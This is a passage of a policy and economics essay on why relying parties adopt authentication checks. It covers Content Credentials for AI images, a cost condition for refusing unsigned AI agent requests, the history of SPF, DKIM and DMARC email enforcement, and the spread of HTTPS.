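A missing record, like a missing signature on a request, is no evidence either way about whether AI made an image. Someone who posts an image of the flooded street without a record may have photographed it with an ordinary phone, cropped a signed photo, or generated the scene and taken a screenshot. A checker that looks only for Content Credentials can't tell these cases apart. A missing watermark is just as uninformative, because many generators don't add one that a given detector can read.

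C2PA warns that when a platform labels some posts as AI-made, viewers may become more likely to believe that the unlabelled ones are real. That belief would have been wrong for 29 of the 43 deepfakes that Rijsbosch and colleagues found, because those 29 had no label.

Content Credentials are better at helping honest people prove where a picture came from than at exposing dishonest ones. A news agency wants to keep the record showing that its photo came from a camera, but someone passing off an AI picture as a photo wants to remove the record and can do so in seconds. Yet social platforms mostly use Content Credentials to find AI content.

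### Why platforms have little to gain

Platforms that check must do engineering work and handle complaints, while most of the benefit goes to viewers. Some complaints are about wrong labels. For example, a photographer who used AI to remove a speck of dust may object to a label that suggests the whole picture is artificial. C2PA discourages the phrase "Made with AI" because it doesn't distinguish a small edit from a fully generated picture. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a review of 40 platforms' policies, found only two, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people appeal when the platform mislabels human-made work. YouTube now lets creators remove a label applied by its own detection system, but not one based on more reliable signals.

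Fear of wrong labels is a good reason to be cautious with software that guesses from a picture's appearance whether AI made it, but a much weaker reason to ignore a valid record in which OpenAI states that its model made the picture.

A platform also loses little by not labelling AI content. An unlabelled AI video looks like any other post, so viewers rarely learn that the platform missed it. Outsiders can't easily count the misses either. Rijsbosch and colleagues had to upload their own files to test four platforms, because the EU's public database of moderation decisions has no filter for labelling by those platforms. New laws in California and the EU may make failing to label riskier. Some studies that Rijsbosch and colleagues cite found lower engagement with labelled posts, which gives creators a reason not to disclose AI use and may make platforms less eager to press them.

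The companies mostly say the work is unfinished. A Google spokesperson told The Washington Post that Content Credentials were one part of its strategy and that adoption would take time. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok told Indicator much the same in 2025 and did not dispute its results. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helped develop the standard, said many platforms read the records but sometimes use them only internally. But Brendan Quinn, who runs IPTC, said the platforms "simply need the will to prioritize it".

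Unfinished work explains some of the failures, such as Pinterest reading one company's Content Credentials but not another's. But Instagram, which labelled only 15 of Indicator's 105 images in March, labelled all 11 files with readable Content Credentials in September. Platforms can therefore label AI-made content using the records that generators already produce, at least when nobody has removed them.

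## When does checking pay for the party that has to do it?

A relying party benefits from refusing requests that lack proof when the forgeries it blocks would have harmed it more than running the checks and losing some honest requests. While few honest senders sign their requests, a strict rule turns away nearly all of a site's good traffic along with the bad. Site owners can therefore all want everyone to check and still have good reason not to go first.

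### Critical mass

Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, modelled why security improvements spread slowly through a network that already works without them. Each user who adopts pays a fixed cost. The benefit depends on who else has adopted, and it never shrinks as more people join. In the simplest version, all users benefit equally and only the share of adopters matters, so a user gains by adopting when

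B(x) > C

where x is the share of users who have adopted, B(x) is the benefit to each adopter at that share, and C is the cost. At the start x is close to zero and B(x) is usually below C. Nobody moves, although many would gain if they all moved together. The share at which B(x) overtakes C is the critical mass, and beyond it adoption continues without outside help.

The size of the critical mass depends on how quickly the benefit grows with adoption. Suppose full adoption is worth 4 units to each user and adopting costs 2. If the benefit grows in proportion to adoption, half of all users must adopt before the rest will follow. Ozment and Schechter preferred a curve that rises steeply and then flattens, B(x) = ln(1 + (e^M − 1)x), where x is the fraction of users who have adopted and M is the benefit at full adoption. On that curve, about 12% is enough.

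Some users may lose by adopting even when the group as a whole gains. The winners could in principle compensate them, but Ozment and Schechter point out that the gains are often spread over too many people for anyone to collect the money.

Thaler and Aboba (2008), in *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?*, reached a similar conclusion from case studies of internet protocols that spread or failed to. Early on, it mattered most that a protocol met a real need and benefited its first users before everyone else joined. Technical quality mattered little at that stage. Protocols also spread most easily when the organisations that had to do the work were the ones that benefited.

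One of their failures is inter-domain multicast, which lets a broadcaster send one stream across several companies' networks, where routers copy it for viewers. Applications got most of the benefit, but network operators had to change their routers. Broadcasters mostly turned to software that copies the stream without the operators' help. Signed agent requests have a similar problem, because the agent company has to sign and the shop has to check, and neither gains much until the other does its part.

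### The cost of turning honest requests away

Authentication has a further drawback in Ozment and Schechter's model. In their example, Bob receives an unsigned email that appears to come from Alice. The email is a forgery if Alice signs everything she sends, but it may well be genuine if she never signs, in which case she expects Bob to read it. If Bob doesn't know whether Alice signs her email, he must either accept unsigned mail, which lets a forger leave off the signature, or reject it and miss mail from everyone who hasn't adopted signing.

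Services that receive requests from agents face the same choice. Suppose an agent sends an email service a valid access token and an instruction to email an outsider. The token doesn't show whether the user asked for that message. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), the service must therefore either refuse all such messages or let this one through.

A simple condition puts numbers on the choice. It is an illustration, not a measured law. Compared with accepting everything, refusing every unproved request pays when

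f·L > (1 − f)(1 − s)·V + c

- f is the forged share of requests
- L is what the relying party loses when it accepts a forgery
- s is the share of honest requests that carry a signature
- V is what an honest request is worth to the relying party
- c is the cost of checking one request

The left side is the loss the shop avoids, averaged over all requests. The right side is the value of the honest but unsigned requests it turns away, plus the cost of checking. The condition assumes that forgeries always fail the check and that honest signatures always pass.

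Suppose the forged share of requests, f, is 2%, slightly below the highest rate of impersonation DataDome found for an AI crawler. Suppose also that an honest order is worth $1 to the shop, a forged order costs it $20, and checking costs almost nothing. Refusing unsigned orders then saves an average of 40 cents per request, but loses 98 cents multiplied by the share of honest orders that are unsigned. Refusal therefore pays only if that share is below about 41%.

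| Loss per accepted forgery | Share of honest requests that must carry a signature before refusing the rest pays |
|---|---|
| $5 | 90% |
| $10 | 80% |
| $20 | 59% |
| $40 | 18% |
| More than $49 | None |

In the last row, forgeries cost the shop more than all the honest orders are worth. It would do better to refuse all agents than to admit them unchecked, so it can demand signatures from the first day.

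The result also depends on what share of forgeries the check catches. If half of them got through, for instance because thieves had stolen keys, the left side would halve. At a loss of $20, checking would then not pay for the shop until 80% of honest orders carried signatures.

### Why both sides wait

Suppose 10% of honest agents sign and a forgery costs the shop $20. Refusing unsigned orders would save the shop 40 cents per request but cost it 88 cents, so the shop accepts them. An agent company then gets nothing from that shop for signing, and the signed share stays at 10%. Ozment and Schechter compare the two sides of such a market to people who own video recorders and shops that rent out tapes. Hu, Peng and Wang (2017) interviewed nine mail administrators for *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols*, and one gave the low number of adopters as a reason not to set up the email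 standards.

By the same arithmetic, the shop does better to fail open when an outage keeps it from verifying any of an agent company's orders. In that case s is zero for that company, and with the figures above, refusing all its orders would cost 98 cents per request to save 40. An attacker can change this by causing undecided results. Once forgeries make up more than about 5% of the undecided orders, the shop does better to fail closed.

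A relying party can avoid the dilemma if it knows which senders always sign. If Bob knows that Alice does, he can reject unsigned mail in her name and still accept unsigned mail from everyone else. In the condition, s then covers only Alice's requests and is close to 100%, so rejecting unsigned ones turns away almost no honest requests.

When SSH, a tool for controlling a computer remotely, first connects to a server, it records that the server can prove its identity and expects proof from then on. Thaler and Aboba report that experts criticised this initial leap of faith but users liked it. The method suits people who return to the same few machines. For servers a user hasn't contacted before, Ozment and Schechter proposed that each domain publish a signed statement that it always authenticates itself.

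Popular sites probably refuse imitations of Claude-User because Anthropic publishes its fetcher's addresses, so they can refuse requests under that name from other addresses with little risk of blocking genuine ones. Sites have no similar rule for catching an impostor who claims no special name.

### Who bears the harm

L includes only the relying party's own losses. If a shop ships headphones on a forged order and has to refund the real customer, the shop bears the loss and so has a strong incentive to find the cheapest way to prevent such losses.

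A relying party bears only part of the loss when a forgery harms its users. A social platform, for example, bears little of the harm when a fake video misleads its viewers. Suppose a forgery does $40 of damage and the relying party bears half. It will not start checking until 59% of honest senders sign. If it bore all of the damage, it would start at 18%.

*Notarized Agents* (2026) describes a scheme in which the service an agent uses signs a receipt for each action, so that the agent's owner doesn't have to rely on the agent's own log. This protects the owner but makes work for the service. The paper says no service would do this in 2026, because there is no legal duty, commercial pressure or user demand.

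The impersonated party may suffer the most, but it has no way to check. When someone sends abusive traffic under a famous company's name, the company's reputation suffers, but the requests go to other people's servers. Signing its own requests helps the company only if those servers check the signatures.

In other cases the victim has no dealings with whoever could have checked. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper that proposes registered companies through which AI agents would act, gives the example of a pedestrian hit by an AI-operated vehicle. It adds that some parties to a transaction, such as a buyer of illegal goods, prefer not to know. Others find not knowing convenient, because checking costs money and loses business, and a party that never checked can plead ignorance. If courts accept that excuse, checking can increase the relying party's losses by taking it away.

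V also leaves out the harm a refusal does to the agent's user. Chen and colleagues gave six open-weight models the block pages that sites had returned to declared agents, and compared their answers with those the models gave from the pages a browser received. The share of answers that differed materially was at least 83 percentage points higher than between two browser visits to the same page. The site doesn't bear the harm of those worse answers, so it may refuse too many agents, just as it may check too few.

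### What can change the balance

Ozment and Schechter list six ways to start adoption: a mandate for everyone, a mandate for some users, bundling with something people already want, adoption inside one organisation, agreements to adopt together, and subsidies. These and some other measures affect different parts of the shop's calculation of whether checking is worthwhile.

| Lever | Effect on the condition |
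|---|---|
| Liability for accepted forgeries | Raises L |
| Mandate with fines | Adds a penalty for not checking |
| Subsidies or free software | Lower c |
| Bundling | Adds a separate benefit, or shares c with another product |
| Better access for signers | Raises s |
| Agreement within a group | Raises s for requests inside the group |
| Limits in place of refusal | Lower the value lost when an honest request is unsigned |

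In the worked example, liability is the strongest of these. Raising the shop's loss from $20 to $40 cuts the signed share it needs for checking to pay from 59% to 18%. Card companies used liability this way when they shifted some fraud losses onto merchants without chip readers. A subsidy that makes a 10-cent check free lowers the needed share only from 69% to 59%, because most of the cost of checking comes from turning away honest customers, which the subsidy doesn't reduce.

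Limits on unsigned requests deserve more attention. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) suggests that services for financial transactions slow down AI systems without an ID but still let them in. Suppose the headphones shop caps the size of unsigned orders. This cuts its loss from a forgery from $20 to $5 and costs it a tenth of the value of honest unsigned orders. The cap saves 30 cents per request and costs at most 10 cents, so it pays even when nobody signs. It also gives agent companies a reason to start signing, since signed orders are exempt from the cap. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* similarly recommends allowing low-risk reads with logging and requiring fresh approval for payments and deletions.

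Some sites already give more access to fetchers that can prove their identity by network address. Anthropic's real fetcher received 90% of the pages behind Akamai that the imitation had been refused, and 80% of those behind Cloudflare. If sites treated signatures the same way, small operators would have a reason to sign. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) raises the possibility of separate channels for agents. A site could then require proof on the agent channel without inconveniencing people, provided that agents had a reason to use it.

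*Notarized Agents* suggests a stronger form of bundling, in which payment goes through only if the service issues a receipt. *When Can Bundling Help Adoption of Network Technologies or Services* argues that bundling may attract more early adopters, but that it is hard to predict when it will help both products.

The historical evidence on the weaker levers is discouraging. By 2006 Visa and Mastercard required online merchants to use HTTPS, yet Ozment and Schechter counted fewer than 300,000 certificates, against 40 million names registered under .com alone. They also expected that subsidised software, rules for US government agencies and bundling would together bring widespread adoption of DNSSEC, which adds signatures to the internet's directory of names, among those who stood to benefit, though they left open how fast. Nearly twenty years later, Misell, Steurer and colleagues (2025) wrote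 in *Measuring the Deployment of DNSSEC Bootstrapping Using Authenticated Signals* that DNSSEC was still not widely deployed. The model explained the obstacle well but did not predict well how much pressure would overcome it.

### Where the condition misleads

In the condition, c is a small charge on each request, but much of the cost comes before the first check, in engineering, training and changes to other systems. If a shop spends $10,000 to set up checks and receives a million agent requests, the setup adds one cent per request and barely changes the threshold at a $20 loss. With 10,000 requests, it adds $1 per request, more than the 40 cents the shop could save, so checking wouldn't pay even if every honest agent signed. Small sites will therefore rarely build their own checks and will need someone else to do it for them.

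Concern for its reputation can also lead a company to check when its direct losses wouldn't justify it. A bank or a news agency can lose more from one well-publicised forgery than the refund it pays. But this incentive works only if people can see which companies check, and they usually can't see whether a company verifies signatures.

The simple version of Ozment and Schechter's model also treats all adopters alike, so only their number matters. But a few companies send much of the AI agent traffic that carries a well-known name, and one of them can raise s sharply by signing all its traffic. On the receiving side, an intermediary can build a check once, spread the cost over all its customers, and set a default that many of them never change.

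The pattern of refusals partly fits the idea that each site weighs its own losses. Chen and colleagues found that retail, travel, finance and government sites refused every kind of automated name, while developer documentation, which gains from being read, refused least. But the choice of intermediary also matters a great deal. Sites behind Akamai refused an unknown research bot 32% of the time and sites behind Cloudflare 0.9% of the time, a gap too wide to explain by thousands of owners each weighing their own losses.

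## What got mail servers to check senders, and why did enforcement stall?

Mail servers began checking senders because a check takes little work and gives the spam filter another clue. Refusing mail that fails is riskier, because a lot of legitimate mail fails too, and for years few domain owners asked receivers to do it. In 2024 Google and Yahoo began requiring large senders to publish authentication records. The rule did not require a strict record, and many owners published only what it required.

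### Three checks on one forged message

Suppose a fraudster sends a customer of the headphones shop an email that appears to come from orders@shop.example and asks her to pay again through a link. An email carries two sender addresses, and the basic mail protocol verifies neither. Mail servers return undeliverable messages to the envelope address, and the customer sees the address in the From line. The fraudster puts his own domain in the envelope address and the shop's in the From line.

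With SPF, the owner of a domain publishes a list of the network addresses that may send its mail, and the receiving server checks whether the sending machine is on the list for the domain in the message's envelope. Here that domain is attacker.example. The fraudster owns it and has listed his own machine, so the message passes.

With DKIM, the sending server signs the message and names a domain, and the receiver checks the signature using that domain's public key, which it fetches from the DNS. The fraudster signs as attacker.example with his own key, so the message passes again. Liu, Akiwate and colleagues (2023) point out in *Forward Pass* that neither standard compares the domain it verifies with the one in the From line.

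DMARC adds that comparison, which engineers call alignment. A message passes when

(SPF passes and its domain matches the From line) or (DKIM passes and its domain matches the From line)

| Check | What the receiving server tests | Result for the forged message |
|---|---|---|
| SPF | Is the sending machine on the list of the envelope's domain? | Pass, for attacker.example |
| DKIM | Does the signature fit the key of the domain that signed? | Pass, for attacker.example |
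| DMARC | Does either of those domains match the From line? | Fail, because the From line names shop.example |

By default, two domains match if they share a registered name, so mail.shop.example matches shop.example. The domain's owner can require an exact match instead.

The shop can also publish a DMARC record that tells receivers how it wants them to handle messages that fail. With "none", the shop requests no special treatment. With "quarantine", it asks receivers to treat the message as suspicious, which usually means putting it in the spam folder, and with "reject", it asks them to refuse it. The record can also list an address where receivers send daily reports on all mail that used the shop's domain. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), the current text of the standard, still leaves the decision to the receiver, which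 can accept a message that fails a reject policy or refuse one that passes. DMARC dates from 2015, but the IETF put it on its formal standards track only on May 20, 2026, according to *IETF publishes updated DMARC specification* (2026).

If a DNS lookup fails, the message neither passes nor fails the sender check. The receiving server can return a temporary error, and the sender's server will normally try again after a short delay, so the receiver doesn't have to decide immediately whether to accept or reject an unverified message.

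### Honest mail that fails

Suppose another customer has an old university address that forwards her mail to Gmail. The shop's genuine receipt reaches Gmail from the university's server, which isn't on the shop's list, so SPF fails. The DKIM signature usually remains valid, because simple forwarding leaves the message unchanged. Herr and Levine therefore forbid domains with a reject policy from relying on SPF alone.

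Mailing lists can break both checks. The list's server sends copies from its own address, and it often adds a footer, which invalidates the author's DKIM signature. Some lists put their own domain on the envelope, so SPF passes, but for a domain that doesn't match the author's From line. One administrator surveyed by Hu and colleagues complained that merely rewrapping a message's lines could invalidate a signature.

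Enforcement can then get people removed from mailing lists through no fault of their own. If a subscriber's mail server rejects list messages because the author's domain asks for rejection, the list software may treat the subscriber's address as dead and cancel the subscription. Herr and Levine tell receivers not to reject mail because of the policy alone, but they concede that few receivers follow this advice. They also advise against a reject policy for domains whose users post to mailing lists. Mailing lists have adapted by putting an address of their own in the From line, which gets the mail through but obscures who wrote it. Engineers have spent a decade on ways to avoid this, and none has come into wide use.

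Some honest mail would fail the checks even if every domain set up all three standards correctly, so email receivers that enforce them would still risk rejecting it. A shop that refuses unsigned agent requests can at least hope to stop turning away honest agents once they all sign.

### Receivers checked before they enforced

In *Security by Any Other Name* (2015), Foster, Larson and colleagues tested 22 large mail providers that served about three quarters of the users in a leaked list of email addresses. They sent the providers mail from a server that SPF forbade, mail with a broken DKIM signature, and mail that violated a DMARC reject policy. They also ran the DNS server for the sending domain, so they could see which providers looked up its records.

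| Standard | Providers that looked up the record | Providers that acted on a failure |
|---|---|---|
| SPF | Almost all | 10 |
| DKIM | 11 | 3 |
| DMARC | 9 | 7 |

The numbers are small, but the contrast between DKIM and DMARC makes sense. A harmless footer can break a DKIM signature, and a broken signature doesn't show the receiver whether the domain's owner wants the message stopped. A DMARC reject policy shows that the owner does. But only two of the 22 providers published such a policy for their own domains. Gmail had solved the problem privately for eBay and PayPal, two heavily impersonated companies, by refusing unsigned mail in their names.

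To test what reached the inbox, Hu and Wang (2018), in *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks*, sent 12 forged emails to accounts at each of 35 popular services in August 2017. The forged sender addresses used three domains: one with no authentication records, one with SPF, DKIM and a policy of none, and Facebook's, which had a reject policy. The contents ranged from a blank message to the text of a real phishing attack.

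| What the service checked | Services | Share of forged mail that reached the inbox, depending on the forged domain |
|---|---|---|
| All three standards | 16 | 3% to 61% |
| SPF or DKIM, but not DMARC | 15 | 43% to 77% |
| Nothing | 4 | 56% to 100% |

Thirty-three of the 35 services delivered at least one forged message to the inbox, and 30 delivered one with the phishing text. The forged domain's policy made the biggest difference. Among the services that checked all three standards, only Apple's iCloud delivered mail forged in Facebook's name (two messages). The same services often delivered mail forged in the names of the other two domains, including the one with a policy of none, whose forgeries they had the information to detect. A second round with 60 forged domains showed the same pattern.

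Only nine of the services showed any warning when a forgery got through. When Hu and Wang forged the address of someone in the recipient's contacts, 25 services displayed that person's photo, contact card or earlier messages beside the forgery.

*Measuring Email Sender Validation in the Wild*, by Deccio, Yadav and colleagues, has the broadest count of receivers that check senders. In October 2020 the researchers had to notify network administrators around the world about a security flaw, and they used the mailing to study the recipients' mail servers. They wrote to each recipient domain from a different sender domain, so a lookup of that sender domain's records showed which recipient was checking. Of 26,695 recipient domains, 85% looked up SPF, 82% DKIM and 54% DMARC, and 53% looked up all three. Of the 19 providers they could compare with the earlier study by Foster's group, 13 (68%) checked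 all three, compared with 23% in that study.

These figures only count checks. All the messages were genuine, so the study couldn't show what the servers would have done with a forgery. In 690 domains, servers fetched the SPF record but never made the further lookup needed to learn whether the sender was on the list. The recipients also all ran networks with a known flaw, so they may have been less careful than average. Popular domains did better. Of the 87 recipients among the thousand most popular sites, 79% looked up DMARC. Five years earlier, *Neither Snow Nor Rain Nor MITM* (Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues, 2015) had found a similar divide between the largest providers, which authenticated mail, and more than 700,000 other servers that lagged behind.

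Receivers started checking well before most senders gave them a policy to act on. In October 2017, when 16 of the 35 email services in Hu and Wang's study already checked DMARC, only 4.6% of the million most popular domains had a valid DMARC record, and 0.6% had a policy of rejecting mail that failed the check. A mail server can look up a record without risking legitimate mail, because it can feed the result to its spam filter along with other signals, whereas a shop that refuses unsigned agents risks losing honest orders.

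### Why administrators checked others and neglected their own records

Hu and colleagues wrote to the administrators of 4,000 popular domains, and nine agreed to take part, two in interviews and seven in written surveys. Of the eight participants whose mail systems the researchers could measure, seven checked all three standards on incoming mail, but only three published both SPF and DMARC records for their own domains.

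A campus administrator explained that he had reason to want senders to his users to publish SPF records, and to check those records, but little reason to publish his own, which would mainly help other organisations protect their users. In return, his domain would gain a better reputation, which Hu and colleagues call a relatively vague benefit. Banks and social networks have a stronger motive to publish, because fraudsters often use their names.

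Two administrators said that a domain without records faced no penalty, since other servers generally accepted its mail unless something else looked suspicious. Some couldn't publish records without help, because another company or department controlled their DNS. Large organisations first have to find out who sends mail in their name. A university department may have bought a marketing tool without telling the central IT office, and a strict policy could stop its newsletters. One participant said that domain owners fear losing mail through their own mistakes.

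That fear leads to weak policies, and receivers have had their own reasons to tolerate failures. The same participant said that it can be easier to retrieve a message from the spam folder than to ask the sender to fix an SPF record and resend it. But if receivers accept mail despite bad records, senders have little reason to fix them. Herr and Levine report that lax enforcement of SPF led many owners to publish extremely broad lists that cover whole ranges of networks. A broad list makes legitimate mail less likely to fail, but it also lets through forgers who can send from an address it covers.

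The study had only nine participants, so it can't measure how common these reasons are. But it took place before any large mailbox provider penalized senders for missing DMARC records, and the participants described the gap that the later rules addressed.

### The large mailbox providers set a minimum

Google started in 2022 by requiring only that mail sent to Gmail addresses have some form of authentication. Neil Kumaran, who manages Gmail's security products, said the number of unauthenticated messages Gmail users received then fell by 75% (Help Net Security, *Google unveils stricter anti-spam rules for bulk email senders*). This rule alone wouldn't stop the forgery in the shop's name, because that message passes SPF and DKIM for the fraudster's own domain.

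Gmail announced stricter rules for bulk senders in October 2023 (Kumaran, 2023, *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*). Yahoo announced similar ones, and Microsoft followed for its consumer mailboxes in 2025.

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | Google and Yahoo require bulk senders to set up SPF, DKIM and a DMARC record |
| April 2024 | Gmail, which had answered failures with temporary errors, starts rejecting some of the mail |
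| May 2025 | Microsoft's rule for large senders takes effect |
| November 2025 | Gmail steps up its temporary and permanent rejections |

Spam Resource's *Google warns* (2025) notes that Google's requirements themselves did not change in November 2025. Only the enforcement became stricter.

Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* defines a bulk sender as one that sends close to 5,000 or more messages to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours. Google counts all mail from the same main domain together, so a company can't avoid the limit by using subdomains, and a domain that reaches the limit once is permanently classed as a bulk sender. Bulk senders must set up both SPF and DKIM, but only one of them has to match the From line. Forwarded and mailing-list mail is exempt from the matching rule, which spares much of the legitimate mail that DMARC would otherwise fail.

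Google applied the rule in stages, which addressed administrators' fear of losing mail through a mistake. It first returned temporary errors, which delay mail without losing it, and each error had a code for the specific fault, such as a failed DKIM check. A sender that had forgotten about a marketing tool could find the problem during the delay. Google began rejecting mail later and increased the rejections gradually. Refusal also hurts a bulk sender far more than it hurts Gmail, because a newsletter company loses all its Gmail readers while Gmail loses one newsletter among many.

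Google's figures suggest that senders responded. A press article reposted by the blog mundo1phone (2024) gives Kumaran's results from October 2024: 65% fewer unauthenticated messages sent to Gmail users, 265 billion fewer in 2024, and 50% more bulk senders following good security practice. If the wording is exact, the 65% is better evidence of a change in senders' behaviour than the earlier 75%, because Gmail can reduce the unauthenticated messages that users receive by blocking more of them, but the number sent falls only when senders authenticate their mail or give up. Neither figure shows how much fraud fell, and only Google can count this mail.

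### How the minimum became the stopping point

The rule for bulk senders requires a DMARC record, but a policy of none is enough. DigiCert's *New policies aim to reduce the amount of unwanted messages* says that Google and Yahoo encouraged stricter policies without requiring them. Google lists permanent blocks for failing either SPF or DKIM, but only a temporary slowdown and the loss of help with delivery problems for a missing DMARC record.

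Berezin's *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* found DMARC records in public DNS for 458,467 of the million most popular domains on July 18, 2026. Only 46.9% of those domains asked receivers to quarantine or reject all failing mail.

| | October 2017 (Hu and Wang) | July 2026 (Berezin) |
|---|---|---|
| Popular domains with a DMARC record | 45,580 | 458,467 |
| Those asking for quarantine or rejection | 10,217 (22%) | about 215,000 (47%) |

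The two counts use different lists of popular domains, so the comparison is rough, but domain owners requested enforcement for about twenty times as many domains in 2026 as in 2017. Growth therefore stalled only toward the end of that period. Berezin found that the enforcing share had fallen by 0.44 percentage points in the thirty days before his count. The drop fits his description of a plateau, but it is weak evidence that owners are abandoning enforcement, because the share also falls when new owners publish a policy of "none" and nobody else changes anything.

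The most common record, which 58,064 domains published in identical form, was:

```
v=DMARC1; p=none;
```

Another 32,682 domains published it without the last semicolon, so about one DMARC record in five is some version of this line. An owner who publishes it asks receivers to do nothing about forgeries and, because it has no address for reports, doesn't find out about them either. Berezin thinks people copied the line to satisfy a checklist and never came back to it.

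A policy of "none" was supposed to be the first stage. Under Herr and Levine's procedure, a domain owner publishes it with a reporting address and uses the reports to find forgotten systems that send mail in the domain's name. The owner fixes those systems, then decides whether to ask for enforcement. This can take many months. A domain whose users post to mailing lists should spend at least a month on "none" and as long on "quarantine" before considering rejection.

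Each later stage means more work and some risk for the owner, and Gmail doesn't require it. The reports are machine-readable files, so the owner needs software or a paid service to interpret them. A stricter policy protects against forgeries in the owner's name, but a small firm that nobody impersonates gains little from it and risks losing legitimate mail, such as invoices. Google can also get much of what it wants without strict policies, because once honest senders authenticate their mail, Gmail can judge each domain by its past behaviour, whatever policy the domain publishes.

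Some of the 53.1% are right to hold back. Given the damage to mailing lists, Google could hardly have demanded a reject policy from everyone. A US federal directive did require one, but only for the government's own domains. But Google could have required a working reporting address, which doesn't disrupt mail delivery and would have given owners the information they need to adopt stricter policies. Berezin says the 2024 mandates clearly increased publication but did not move owners on to enforcement.

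The shop's policy can affect whether a forged email reaches its customer. If the policy is none, the email fails DMARC, but the shop has not asked Gmail to stop it, so Gmail's other filters have to catch it. In Hu and Wang's 2017 test, the phishing text reached inboxes at Gmail, Yahoo and iCloud when the impersonated domain had a policy of none.

### Spammers can pass every check

A spammer can register a domain, publish all three records correctly and pass every check. Herr and Levine say that a DMARC pass means only that the domain's owner authorised its use, and they encourage receivers to keep other defences against abuse by senders who pass. DMARC also doesn't cover lookalike domains, such as shop-example.com, or display names, so a fraudster can put "Headphones Shop" in front of any address he owns.

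Authentication gives the receiver a name to which it can attach a reputation. If a message passes, the receiver can count it for or against the domain, but a message that fails should not affect the domain's reputation, since a forger may have sent it. Google uses the name this way when it asks bulk senders to keep the share of messages reported by users as spam below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%. Senders above 0.3% lose access to help with delivery problems. A spammer who authenticates can still send mail, but complaints will build up against a domain he has to pay for. He can buy another domain, just as the operator of a misbehaving agent can move to a new address.

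### Two companies, and everyone else

Reputation favours senders whom the large receivers already know, and there are fewer and fewer large receivers. Berezin found that 659,000 of the million domains received mail. Google's business service handled incoming mail for 21.8% of them and Microsoft's for 16.8%, while the next largest provider he could name had 1.9%. The share of mail-receiving domains that ran their own mail server fell from 44.6% in 2016 to 22.4% by July 2026.

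Concentration makes checking easier to spread, since two companies can turn it on for hundreds of thousands of domains whose owners never think about SPF. But the bulk-sender rules don't cover mail to those domains. Google applies the rules only to mail for personal Gmail accounts, and the domains in Berezin's count use its business service. The two companies influence senders largely through their consumer mailboxes, which his figures leave out.

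This arrangement causes problems for small operators. Sean Kamath, who runs two mail servers for his family, commented under Berezin's article that Google usually marked his mail as spam and that Hotmail claimed he was on a block list. He had considered a quarantine policy but feared it would make things worse, and he had no time to process the reports. Berezin replied that a stricter policy was safer than it felt and suggested applying it at first to a quarter of failing mail. The May 2026 revision of DMARC dropped the setting that allowed this.

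## How did browsers make HTTPS the norm?

*HTTPS by default* (2025), by Thompson, Acer and colleagues on Google's Chrome team, reports that Chrome loaded 30–45% of pages over HTTPS in 2015 and 95–99% by about 2020. In those years certificates became free, hosting companies began installing them automatically, and browsers gradually treated sites without one worse. Google let bulk email senders stop at a policy of "none", but it kept raising the minimum for websites. In October 2026 it announced that Chrome now asks all users for permission before opening a public site without HTTPS.

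### What the browser checks

Suppose a customer opens the headphones shop at https://shop.example. The shop's server sends its certificate, and the browser makes four tests before it shows the page:

1. The certificate names shop.example.
2. Today's date falls between the certificate's start and expiry dates.
3. A certificate authority on the browser's trusted list signed the certificate, directly or through a chain of other certificates.
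4. The server holds the matching private key, which it demonstrates by signing part of the opening exchange.

The browser may also check that the certificate appears in the public logs and that the authority has not revoked it. If the checks succeed, the browser and the server encrypt everything that follows, so nobody on the network between them can read or change it.

If a test fails, the browser shows a full-page warning in place of the shop. A Chromium guide lists three possible causes: an expired certificate, a badly configured server, or an attacker on the network. The browser can't reliably tell which is responsible. Many failures are not attacks, because site owners often misconfigure HTTPS. In *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*, Felt, Barnes and colleagues cite a count of 3.9 billion encrypted connections, 1.54% of which produced errors.

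Browsers could be stricter than mail servers because a website's owner can usually fix the fault, whereas a sender cannot fix an email that a mailing list has altered. An expired certificate stops every visitor at once, so the owner soon hears about it and can install a new one.

### The sites that had nothing to check

Browsers supported HTTPS before 1996 (Mirian, Thompson and colleagues, 2018, *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail*). But for the next two decades they opened ordinary HTTP pages, which need no certificate, without any warning, even though they showed a full-page warning for a shop whose certificate had expired the day before.

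An attacker could use this gap against a shop that did have a certificate. If the customer typed shop.example without the "https", her browser first tried an unencrypted connection. Someone running the café's Wi-Fi could intercept that connection, fetch the real pages from the shop over HTTPS, pass them to her over HTTP and read her password when she submitted it. Her browser would show no certificate warning because it had never requested a certificate. An impostor who leaves the signature off an agent's request gets past a shop in the same way.

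A site can close the gap for itself with HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS), which tells the browser to use only HTTPS with that site from then on. Like SSH, this relies on a first visit that nobody has tampered with, so browser makers also ship a built-in list of sites that always use HTTPS. *The State of https Adoption on the Web*, a study by Kerschbaumer, Braun and colleagues from Firefox's maker, Mozilla, reports that the list had slightly over 106,000 entries in early 2025. A browser can treat missing proof as failed proof for those sites, but it could do so for the billions of others only once HTTPS had become normal.

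### Free certificates, then growing pressure

Most certificate authorities charged yearly fees that could reach hundreds of dollars, and site owners had to install each certificate and renew it on time. In *How to bring HTTPS to the masses*, Aertsen (2016) blamed technical complexity and poor economic incentives for the delay in encrypting the web.

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority that issues free certificates, opened to the public in December 2015. To confirm that an applicant controls a domain, a certificate authority can, for example, ask the applicant to put a particular file on the site. Let's Encrypt automates that check, and its software can install the certificate on common types of server. Felt and colleagues report that it had more than 20 million active certificates by January 2017.

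Google and the browser makers also gave sites reasons to switch. Google began counting HTTPS in its search rankings in 2014, though only as "a very lightweight signal". Browser makers limited some new features, including service workers (scripts that let a site keep working offline), to secure pages, and later began labeling insecure pages.

| Date | What changed | HTTPS share of page loads around then |
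|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Google's search ranking starts to favour HTTPS slightly | Under 30% in Firefox |
| December 2015 | Let's Encrypt opens to the public | 30–45% in Chrome |
| January 2017 | Chrome 56 labels HTTP pages "Not secure" if they ask for passwords or card numbers | More than half in desktop Chrome |
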